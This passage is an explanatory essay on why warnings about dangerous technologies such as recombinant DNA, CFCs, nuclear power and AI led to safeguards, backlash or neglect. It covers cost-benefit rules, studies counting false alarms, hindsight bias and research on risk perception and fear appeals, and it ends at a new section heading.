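# Why some warnings about dangerous technology led to safeguards and others to backlash or neglect

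## What counts as a successful warning?

A warning about a technology is a public or official claim that it may cause serious harm, made before anyone has established that it does. Scientists, engineers, officials and campaigners have issued such warnings about chemicals, power stations, crops, software and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some warnings led governments and companies to adopt protective rules, others contributed to people rejecting the whole technology, and many changed almost nothing. Five cases from the last decades of the twentieth century cover most of that range.

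- Recombinant DNA: in 1974 a committee of biologists under Paul Berg asked colleagues to halt certain experiments that join DNA from different organisms, because the altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. Researchers kept to the halt, a conference at Asilomar in California proposed safety rules in February 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on that basis in June 1976, which it later relaxed.
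- Ozone-destroying chemicals: in 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Researchers reported a hole in that layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to cut production, which they later ended almost entirely.
- The year 2000 problem: during the 1990s programmers warned that software with two-digit years would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 brought only minor faults.
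- Nuclear power: critics warned from the 1960s on that a reactor accident could spread radiation over a wide area, and accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) gave them a hearing. Safety rules tightened, but the United States also went decades without starting a new plant, and Italy and Germany closed theirs.
- Genetically modified crops: when these crops reached Europe in 1996, campaigners warned of harm to health and the environment. Supermarkets dropped the products and national bans added up to a de facto moratorium in the European Union, although scientific reviews have since found approved crops no riskier to eat than conventional ones.

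### Four possible outcomes

Proportionate safeguards are protective measures whose cost is in keeping with the likelihood and size of the harm, judged by what people knew at the time. Their visible signs are spending on repairs or containment, enforced rules, and continued use of the technology in a safer form. Backlash is rejection of the technology, or of the people who warn about it, beyond what the evidence supports. Its signs can include cancelled projects, bans that remain after years of reassuring tests, and people losing their jobs after giving warnings.

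Neglect means taking little or no protective action despite a credible warning. Safeguards get no budget and no rule is made, though someone may draft a code that nobody adopts. Complacency is the later weakening of safeguards or attention after a period without disaster, as when inspections lapse or safety budgets shrink. Loosening a rule because of new evidence is not complacency. The NIH, for example, could reasonably relax its guidelines once years of experiments had turned out mostly safe.

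One technology can have several of these outcomes, as nuclear power did. Classifying an outcome also requires judging whether the response was justified. Cancelling a power station is backlash if the plant was worth building given the known risk, and a proportionate response if it was not. The same difficulty arises with "policy overreaction", which the political scientist Moshe Maor's *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) defines as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits. Since the costs and benefits may be objective or perceived, Maor treats overreaction as partly a fact and partly a matter of interpretation.

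In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019), Maor argues that politicians who feel vulnerable to voters sometimes deliberately overreact to please them or underreact to avoid blame. Deliberate underreaction can lead to deliberate overreaction. If Maor is right, even a well-founded and well-worded warning can be neglected because politicians want to avoid blame.

### Being right and being reasonable

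Whether the feared harm was real is a separate question from whether the response was reasonable given what people knew at the time, though people often confuse the two. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that Berg separated them in 2007. He said the biologists had "overestimated the risks", but they had no data to go on, and "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". On that view, the recombinant DNA warning was close to a false alarm (a warning about a hazard that later evidence shows to be absent or negligible), but the caution was still justified. The reverse happens when an official ignores a credible warning and is lucky that no harm follows.

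Judging a response by what was known at the time requires a rule for how much precaution a risk deserves. The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic rule in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge, the *Anna C*, had broken loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and sunk with its cargo while the attendant who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of a breakaway (P) multiplied by the gravity of the resulting injury (L).

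Hand applied the rule to conditions before the accident, when January days were short and barges were constantly being moved amid the wartime bustle. He also limited the rule, remarking that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The attendant had to go ashore sometimes, but had no excuse for a 21-hour absence that included the working day.

Most safeguards remove only part of a risk, so the rule needs one more term. A safeguard is worth its cost if

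probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost.

If engineers put the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.02 × $500 billion, or $10 billion. A safeguard that halves the risk cuts the expected loss by $5 billion, so it is worth paying up to that amount for it.

If 100 countries each faced this risk and each paid $5 billion for the safeguard, on average 98 of them would have avoided disaster even without it. Of the other two, the safeguard would save one and fail in the other. Together, the countries would spend $500 billion to avert one loss of $500 billion, so they would break even. But 98 governments would have no averted disaster to show their voters, and one would have paid for the safeguard and suffered the disaster anyway.

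The same arithmetic rules out some precautions. A $20 billion safeguard against this hazard costs too much, and it would still have been a bad purchase in a country where the disaster then struck. Removing the whole risk with a ban is worth at most $10 billion, and a ban also gives up everything useful the technology would have provided. With this comparison, one can at least try to measure whether a precaution goes "beyond what the evidence supports".

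The probability is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, but a rough estimate is often enough because the decision depends only on whether the probability exceeds a threshold. If the halving safeguard costs $1 billion, it pays for itself at any probability above 0.4 percent, so people who estimate the probability at 1 percent and at 10 percent should both buy it. Shulman and Thornley rely on this point in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Their risk estimates are rough, but they argue that it is often enough for the true risks to exceed "some low value".

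The share of the risk that a safeguard would remove can be harder to estimate than the risk itself. The economist Charles Jones uses a similar rule in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones takes a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI and values an average American's remaining life at about 180 times a year's consumption. For effectiveness, Jones assumes that spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its level. These figures suggest spending about 1.8 percent of national income (0.01 × 1% × 180). Jones calls the effectiveness figure plausible, but nobody has measured it. In Jones's fuller model, the scenarios that justify no spending are essentially those that combine a low risk with an ineffective remedy. If a warning identifies a danger but no workable protection, a government therefore has little to spend money on, even if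 the warning is sound.

### Why hindsight is a poor judge

People do not naturally judge decisions this way once they know the outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of described medical decisions, from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one description, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy but kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the odds were identical.

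Twenty students is a tiny sample, but a larger study found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) described the heart operation to 692 people and told each of them only one outcome. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Even the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count showed the gap (1.71 against 0.96). When asked whether one should take the outcome into account, participants in every condition averaged above 4 on a five-point scale, so most of them apparently judged by results on principle rather than by mistake.

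The principle has some merit because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a bad outcome can be evidence about what the decision-maker knew and the public did not. After a reactor accident, for example, people can reasonably wonder whether the operator had seen the fault. This argument doesn't apply when the person judging the decision already has all the information the decision-maker had, as the participants in both studies did.

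A second bias, hindsight bias, distorts people's estimates of the odds. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome assign it a higher prior probability than people who do not. Both biases skew judgments of warnings in the same direction. When no disaster comes, the danger looks as if it had always been small and the money spent on prevention looks wasted. If prevention is why no disaster came, this is called the preparedness paradox. When disaster does come, the one correct memo seems to stand out, though it may have been hard to spot among the others at the time.

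### Credit, and the trouble with famous cases

Even a reasonable response may owe little to the warning that came before it. Other causes are nearly always at work, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that shaped technology policy, notes that safety regulation was already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants before the Three Mile Island accident. Yet the accident is often blamed for ending the construction of American reactors. The catalogue also lists two triggers for European opposition to modified crops, the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. It rates both as having low relevance to the crops, and nobody knows how much either contributed.

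The Asilomar case poses a similar problem. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the scientists' self-policing as a small part of a larger process in which city councils and residents also bargained over the rules. The later safety record doesn't show whether the rules were needed, because we would expect the same record if containment worked or if there was little danger to contain.

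Some warnings are also more likely to be remembered than others. Dramatic failures attract inquiries and books, but as Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up commissions to study policy decisions that turned out well. Warnings that faded away leave even less of a record. This uneven record can distort the lessons people draw. In one less familiar case, some astronomers worried from about 2005 that deliberately sending messages into space might attract hostile aliens. They called for a conference and a pause, but colleagues largely ignored them at first. A committee drafted principles in 2007 that nobody adopted, later conferences reached no agreement, and people kept transmitting.

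AI Impacts' account of scientists and the end of the world covers this dispute alongside those over recombinant DNA and AI. In all three, experts disagreed about the size of the risk, and some asked for a temporary halt. Only the biologists had got one when the piece appeared in late 2023. Someone who knew only the Asilomar story would think that scientists who ask for a halt tend to get it.

The five cases at the start of this section are all famous, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely the next warning is to lead to a rule or a ban. That estimate would have to include forgotten warnings too. The famous cases are still useful for studying how a warning led to a rule or a ban, sometimes in great detail.

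### Warnings, warning shots and fire alarms

Debates about AI often refer to both warnings, which are statements by people or institutions, and warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events that make a larger danger more believable. Some writers define warning shots much more narrowly. *Warning shot*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by raising concern about later catastrophes. The entry acknowledges that usage is loose, and even Chernobyl would not clearly qualify under its strict definition.

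The size of a warning shot is a poor guide to its effect. AI Impacts, for example, rates the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure. People can also draw opposite conclusions from a near miss. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the example of the Cold War, whose close calls some people see as proof that nuclear war was likely and others see as proof that the system worked.

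Fear alone might also change little in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals competing to build human-level AI, where the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, a limited disaster convinces the rivals that the technology is more dangerous, but they keep racing because coming second is still close to worthless. A rival who trusts its own safety work more than its competitor's may even speed up. The disaster matters only if it moves governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for damage. That conclusion depends heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption. What makes a reaction to a warning shot effective is still a research question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

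In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a fire alarm as a signal that makes it socially safe to act. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Each student looked to the others for a sign of alarm and saw calm faces. Yudkowsky observes that an alarm bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and that leaving won't look foolish.

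A reader of the essay replied that people also obey alarms because schools drill them to do so from childhood. If so, a successful warning depends partly on people agreeing beforehand what the signal will mean. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that people at various times proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs that general human-level AI was close. Machines passed each one, but there was no general agreement, before or after, that it was the alarm.

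## How often are warnings about technology right, and how often are they ignored?

Two studies have tried to count false alarms about technology. Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, judged 13 of 31 warnings, or 42 percent, to be false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, two environmental health researchers, examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only 4, or 5 percent, to be real false alarms. The percentages differ mostly because Mazur started with a set of warnings, while Hansen and Tickner started with warnings that had already been called false. Nobody has a comparable figure for correct warnings that people ignored, although some examples are well documented.

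### Thirty-one health warnings

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Mazur studied 31 American health warnings from 1948 to 1971, on subjects such as fluoridated water, birth control pills, nuclear weapons tests and the pesticide DDT. He took the cases from a 1977 study by Edward Lawless, who had chosen 45 technological alarms from more than 200 reported in the news since the Second World War. Mazur wanted old cases because scientists had since had decades to settle who was right. Eighteen of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not.

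Mazur then looked for clues that a newspaper reader could have used at the time to judge a warning. The best clue was where the story came from. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also less likely to be true if they appeared when the news was already full of other health threats.

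Some warnings got extra publicity because their sources or journalists worked unusually hard to spread them. These warnings were about as likely to be valid as those with routine coverage. This makes sense if publicity depends mainly on how hard someone pushes a story, since people can push a false story as hard as a true one.

The most influential warning of the period, Rachel Carson's attack on DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962), fit neither of Mazur's patterns. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in the magazine *Resources*. Her readers also remembered two other recent alarms, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Mazur's patterns only change the odds that a warning is true, and because the 31 cases are split among several kinds of source,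 a few changed verdicts could undo that difference.

The sample is also limited because Lawless followed no firm rules in choosing cases, and every case had already made the news. A reviewer of Mazur's book wrote in the journal *Choice* that no comparable study exists of true warnings that got neither publicity nor a response.

### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013, mostly describe hazards that authorities were slow to act on. Critics of precaution worry about the opposite mistake, regulating dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume, examines 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation.

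Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real. On the scale they borrowed from climate science, high confidence means 67 to 95 percent. A case would usually not qualify if official scientific reviews disagreed. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
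|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were the 1977 US warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and the long reluctance of US regulators to approve irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable at the time. Saccharin did cause bladder cancer in rats, for instance, and nobody could have known then that the mechanism apparently does not apply to humans.

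### Why the results differ

Mazur judged warnings by whether they were true, while Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated a danger that wasn't there. Their definition excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because health agencies went on recommending it. A small study in 1998 had suggested a link with autism, and large studies later found none. Vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell despite the agencies' advice, so a false warning can do harm without leading to regulation.

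The rate depends even more on how undecided cases are treated. Adding all 32 of them and all 11 unregulated alarms to the four accepted cases would give 47 of 88, or 53 percent. That would be too many, since some of those alarms were probably sound. The unregulated ones include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Still, the same table can give a rate of 5 percent or about half, depending on the definition.

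Hansen and Tickner also cite Mazur as a source for seven of the alleged false alarms in their table, but they do not accept any of the seven as false alarms. They classify two, mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer MSG, as real risks and the cranberry scare as undecided.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought their criteria were biased towards precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) responded to an earlier version of the study and objected that it labelled many uncertain risks "real" without any demonstrated harm. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and took children's exposure to contaminated soil as proof that dioxin was dangerous. The burden of proof is also uneven, because a doubtful case can never count as a false alarm. This is why genetically modified crops are among the undecided cases.

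Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, though they concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their evidence can't support this comparison, because the missed warnings come from the first *Late lessons* volume, whose editors had set out to find them. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

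The study is more convincing as a check on the critics. Its 88 cases came largely from a few books written to show that regulators overreact, so the writers had every reason to choose good examples. Yet their lists included real hazards such as ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, so accusations of overreaction evidently need as much checking as warnings do.

### An undecided case, revisited

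Mobile phones are a good test of the "undecided" label because researchers have studied them much more since 2013. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic". A 2024 review for the organisation covered 63 papers and found no association between phone use and brain tumours. *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* (2025) criticises the organisation's reviews, but reports that the risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer* (2025), a Spanish study, describes "moderate certainty" evidence that phones likely do not cause the main brain tumours.

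Evidence on young people had been particularly lacking. *A review of potential health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure* (2026) describes a study in 14 countries that compared 899 brain tumour patients aged 10 to 24 with 1,910 other young people. Heavier phone users had no higher risk. Their risk looked slightly lower, probably because people misremembered their phone use or changed it when early symptoms appeared. Because of these biases, the researchers could not rule out a small increase in risk.

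The dispute over the health effects of cellphone radiation continues. *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection* (2025) reports that advisers to the cancer agency asked for a new evaluation in 2019 and again in 2024, partly because of new animal experiments, but that the agency had not set a date. In September 2026 the US government opened its own inquiry, though IFLScience doubts in *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026) that it will add much.

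The mobile phone case has moved much closer to being a false alarm but does not yet qualify as one. Under Hansen and Tickner's rules, it could remain undecided for as long as official bodies disagree. Even if they all agreed that phones don't cause cancer, it would count as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the fear that they did.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Asbestos is the standard example of a missed warning, a correct one that nobody acted on in time. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health. More warnings followed, along with recommendations to study how many asbestos workers were dying. But the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) recounts that nobody systematically monitored the workers' health, although the techniques of the day were good enough to do so.

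Britain introduced controls on asbestos dust in 1931, after a government survey found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the workers it examined. The rules covered factories but not the many builders and insulation workers who handled asbestos. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain banned the last type still in use in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report, and a ban covered the whole European Union from 2005. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

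A ban would have been hard to justify in 1898, because nobody yet suspected cancer. But dust control and a register of workers' deaths would have been cheap, and the register would have shown the scale of the problem decades earlier.

Industry control of research obstructed warnings about leaded petrol. Senior public health scientists warned against the product in 1925, when the US government held a one-day hearing. From then until the 1970s, the industry had a near-monopoly on studies of it, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013). The industry also argued that "normal" levels of lead in the blood were "natural" and therefore safe. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

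The same chapter counts only five precautionary actions among the 34 case studies in the two *Late lessons* volumes. The editors chose the cases for their lessons, so this count doesn't show that people ignore 85 percent of sound warnings. Among the exceptions, regulators moved quickly against the hormone drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP after doctors or victims noticed between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer or of lowered sperm counts. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, which makes them much easier to overlook or deny. Companies also had a motive for denial, because in virtually all the cases they expected to profit from carrying on while other people bore most of the cost of the harm.

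### The dispute over precaution

The *Late lessons* volumes defend the precautionary principle, the rule that protective action may be justified before science has proved the harm. Much of the argument about the principle arises because it has several versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible harm. This version leaves plenty of room to weigh costs.

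Critics of the precautionary principle usually have a stricter version in mind. *Understanding the Precautionary Principle and Its Threat to Human Welfare* (Burnett, 2009) describes it as requiring action against any new technology that might do harm, even without evidence. Taken literally, that rule defeats itself, because the precaution might do harm too. Nitrites in bacon, for example, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so banning them would have increased that risk.

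In 1978, American regulators lowered the permitted amount of nitrite in bacon and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the reaction that forms dangerous compounds. Hansen and Tickner recount that after less than a year of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of these compounds. One of the critics' books nevertheless listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares of recent times.

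The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. The Globalist's *Risk and Precaution*, written from an American point of view, notes that the European Commission's 2000 guidance ties the precautionary principle to risk assessment, proportionality and cost-benefit analysis. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should trigger action. The European Environment Agency distinguishes several levels of evidence, from "scientifically based suspicion" up to proof "beyond reasonable doubt". Under Hand's rule, a measure that imposes a small burden needs less proof than a ban.

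### Can anyone recognise a Cassandra?

Cassandra, in Greek myth, foresaw disasters and was never believed. In *Warnings* (2017), the former US security officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy use the name for experts whose correct warnings go unheeded, such as the engineers and scientists who said that New Orleans could flood. They offer a checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", for spotting such people beforehand. It has 24 factors, each of which the user scores as high, medium, low or absent, in four groups:

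- The warning: whether a response is available, and whether people dismiss the danger because it has never happened before, sounds outlandish or seems too big to take in.
- The decision-makers: whether responsibility is spread too thinly, the subject is too complex for them, or the remedy offends their ideology.
- The expert: whether the person has proven technical expertise, relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible. An off-putting personality also counts as a typical sign.
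- The critics: whether they have a professional stake in the old view, lack expertise, or say that now is not the time.

In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke also offers a simple test for real Cassandras, which is whether they give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong.

Nobody appears to have tested the checklist on a mixed set of true and false warnings. Clarke and Eddy derived it from disasters in which the expert had been right, so they could not see how often mistaken experts fit the same description. A reader of Clarke's article *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette raised this problem, pointing out that someone who forecast a slump for every major city in the world would be right about a few but would deserve no credit. Many of the factors also explain why people ignore a warning, which has little to do with whether it is true, since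 cranks can be off-putting and outlandish too. The items about expertise and data are more promising as signs of a true warning, and they fit Mazur's finding about scientific institutions.

The closest thing to a test of the checklist is one investor's attempt to use it. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) scores the warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund was a huge fraud. His accuser is one of the book's heroes. The expert scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so the checklist would have given the case a fairly low priority. The reviewer then started on several other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, and kept getting "maybe".

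## What makes people act on an alarming message?

How much people fear a technology often has little to do with how many people it kills. Cars kill far more people than nuclear reactors, but reactors have met much more opposition. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied this gap by asking people to rate hazards and by examining how societies react to accidents. Others have run hundreds of experiments on whether frightening people gets them to protect themselves. On average it helps slightly, and it works better when the message also offers a remedy people believe in.

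### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked small groups of Americans to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while 15 professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The researchers also collected ratings of each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is and how much dread it arouses.

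A hazard's ratings for dread and deadliness, together with people's own estimates of how many deaths it causes, almost perfectly predicted how risky the students and League members judged it to be. The experts' judgments mostly followed the number of deaths per year and did not follow any of the nine characteristics.

Many of the characteristics overlap. People tend to think, for instance, that the risks they take voluntarily are also familiar and controllable. Slovic's team therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) maps 81 hazards on two of them:

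- Dread: how uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly, unfair and involuntary a risk seems.
- Unfamiliarity: how new, invisible and poorly understood a risk seems, and how long its harm takes to appear.

Nuclear power scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity, while bicycles score low on both. Dread matters more for policy, because people want stricter regulation of the hazards they dread most. These scores are averages across people, so they can explain why reactors frighten people more than bicycles do, but not why one person fears reactors and a neighbour doesn't.

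Unfamiliarity helps explain why an accident with few deaths can have large effects. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, point out that a train crash can kill many people with little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people feel they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear plant or a recombinant DNA laboratory can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. An event's "signal value" is how much it seems to reveal about future harm.

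Alarm at a single accident can be reasonable when the technology is new. Railways have had so many accidents that one more barely changes anyone's estimate of the danger. But if a new type of plant has a serious accident after only a few years of operation, its engineers may well have underestimated the accident rate.

### From accident to crisis

Kasperson and colleagues, who included Slovic, call the wider process the "social amplification of risk". They compare society to a stereo receiver that can turn a signal up or down. The accident at Three Mile Island was one of their main examples, and it illustrates the steps:

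1. An event produces information. Part of a reactor core melted in 1979, although Kasperson and colleagues thought the released radiation was unlikely to kill anyone.
2. Scientists, officials, journalists and campaigners select some of the information and pass it on in a stronger or weaker form. During the accident, the public heard that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days.
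3. People interpret what they hear using rules of thumb, their own values and the opinions of friends and colleagues. They then decide whether to put up with the risk or demand action.
4. Institutions respond. Regulators tightened the rules, and operators around the world shut down their reactors more often for safety checks.
5. The costs spread. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, burdened the rest of the nuclear industry and may have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering.

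Each response to a warning can set off further reactions. When Switzerland found bacteria in its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese in the 1980s, it recalled and burned 200 tons. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25 percent, regardless of where the cheese was made. A response can also increase the physical danger. The extra safety checks after Three Mile Island led to more shutdowns and restarts, which are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

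Kasperson and colleagues expect alarm to grow when coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public, reports are dramatic, or the subject has frightening associations, such as mushroom clouds. Heavy coverage can raise alarm even when it is accurate. The same process can also dampen alarm. In the 1980s Americans showed little concern about radon gas in their homes or driving without seat belts, although both risks were serious and well documented.

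The framework is better at describing a crisis afterwards than at predicting one. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict how the public responds to a new risk. The framework also makes it easy to overstate an accident's effects, as people often do with Three Mile Island.

Kasperson and colleagues also argue that calculations of deaths and damage leave out real harms, such as lost trust in institutions, and that public alarm can correct the omission. They reject the idea that experts know the "true" risk and the public distorts it. If they are right, a reaction that looks like backlash when judged by the experts' figures may be partly justified.

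The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman makes a similar point by dividing risk into "hazard" and "outrage". Hazard is the likelihood and size of the harm, which is what experts usually measure. Outrage depends on whether the risk seems imposed, unfair or out of people's control, and on whether those responsible seem honest and responsive. If a factory has hidden a small chemical leak from its neighbours, they will probably still be angry, and more technical detail will do little to calm them.

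On this view, people are likely to neglect a serious hazard that causes little outrage, as they did with radon, a natural gas for which there is no company to blame. A small hazard that causes great outrage may lead to backlash. But outrage can also be evidence about the hazard, because a company that hid one leak may be hiding others.

### Fear works better with a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people to act by describing the harm they will suffer if they do not. Such messages can fail. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described people who avoided thinking about an alarming topic, played down the threat or became aggressive towards the communicator.

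In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation called the extended parallel process model. According to Witte, people first judge the threat: how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

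People with high efficacy try to control the danger by taking the recommended action, while those with low efficacy try to control their fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting the messenger. Suppose a city tells parents that old pipes may be putting lead in their children's drinking water. Parents who can collect a free filter will probably do so, but those who hear only about brain damage may decide that the city is exaggerating. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a study of messages about alcohol, describes this model as one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals.

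The largest test of fear appeals is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier experiments on 248 samples with 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means a typical person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50 percent.

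Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, but messages without such a statement still had a positive effect on average. Fear appeals also worked better when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, than when they asked for a lasting habit. The study found no conditions under which they backfire.

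That conclusion is about averages, and individual results vary widely. In one of the included experiments, from 1966, a frightening message changed behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations in the low-efficacy group and by 1.71 in the high-efficacy group, with more than 230 people in each. But another experiment from the same year, with 52 smokers, found a strong effect in the wrong direction (−1.57).

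Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, set a much stricter standard, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, rather than what they thought or intended. Only six qualified. In these, raising the threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations, but only when efficacy was high. Raising efficacy had a larger effect, 0.71 standard deviations, but only when the threat was high.

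Both analyses find that efficacy helps, but Tannenbaum and colleagues find a weaker benefit from fear without it, while Peters and colleagues find none. Their different methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged effects on intentions and behavior, although a frightening film can change what people say they intend to do without changing what they do. They also compared messages with and without efficacy statements across separate experiments, which differed in other ways too. The stricter analysis by Peters and colleagues avoids both problems, but its six experiments are too few to settle the matter.

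A newer meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separates the two kinds of efficacy. It pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, measuring intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when the message explained that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when it did not. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no clear difference (0.29 with and 0.31 without). However, only one of the 84 papers had varied self-efficacy on its own, so this result does not show that it is unimportant. Albarracín had also worked on the earlier meta-analysis, and most of the experiments were the same, so the newer one is not an independent check.

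There is still little evidence on actual behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured vaccination itself. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found the same uptake with both.

Fear can also have unwanted effects. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism. Researchers still disagree about whether to use fear. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours such messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective.

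### What happens to trust when experts admit uncertainty

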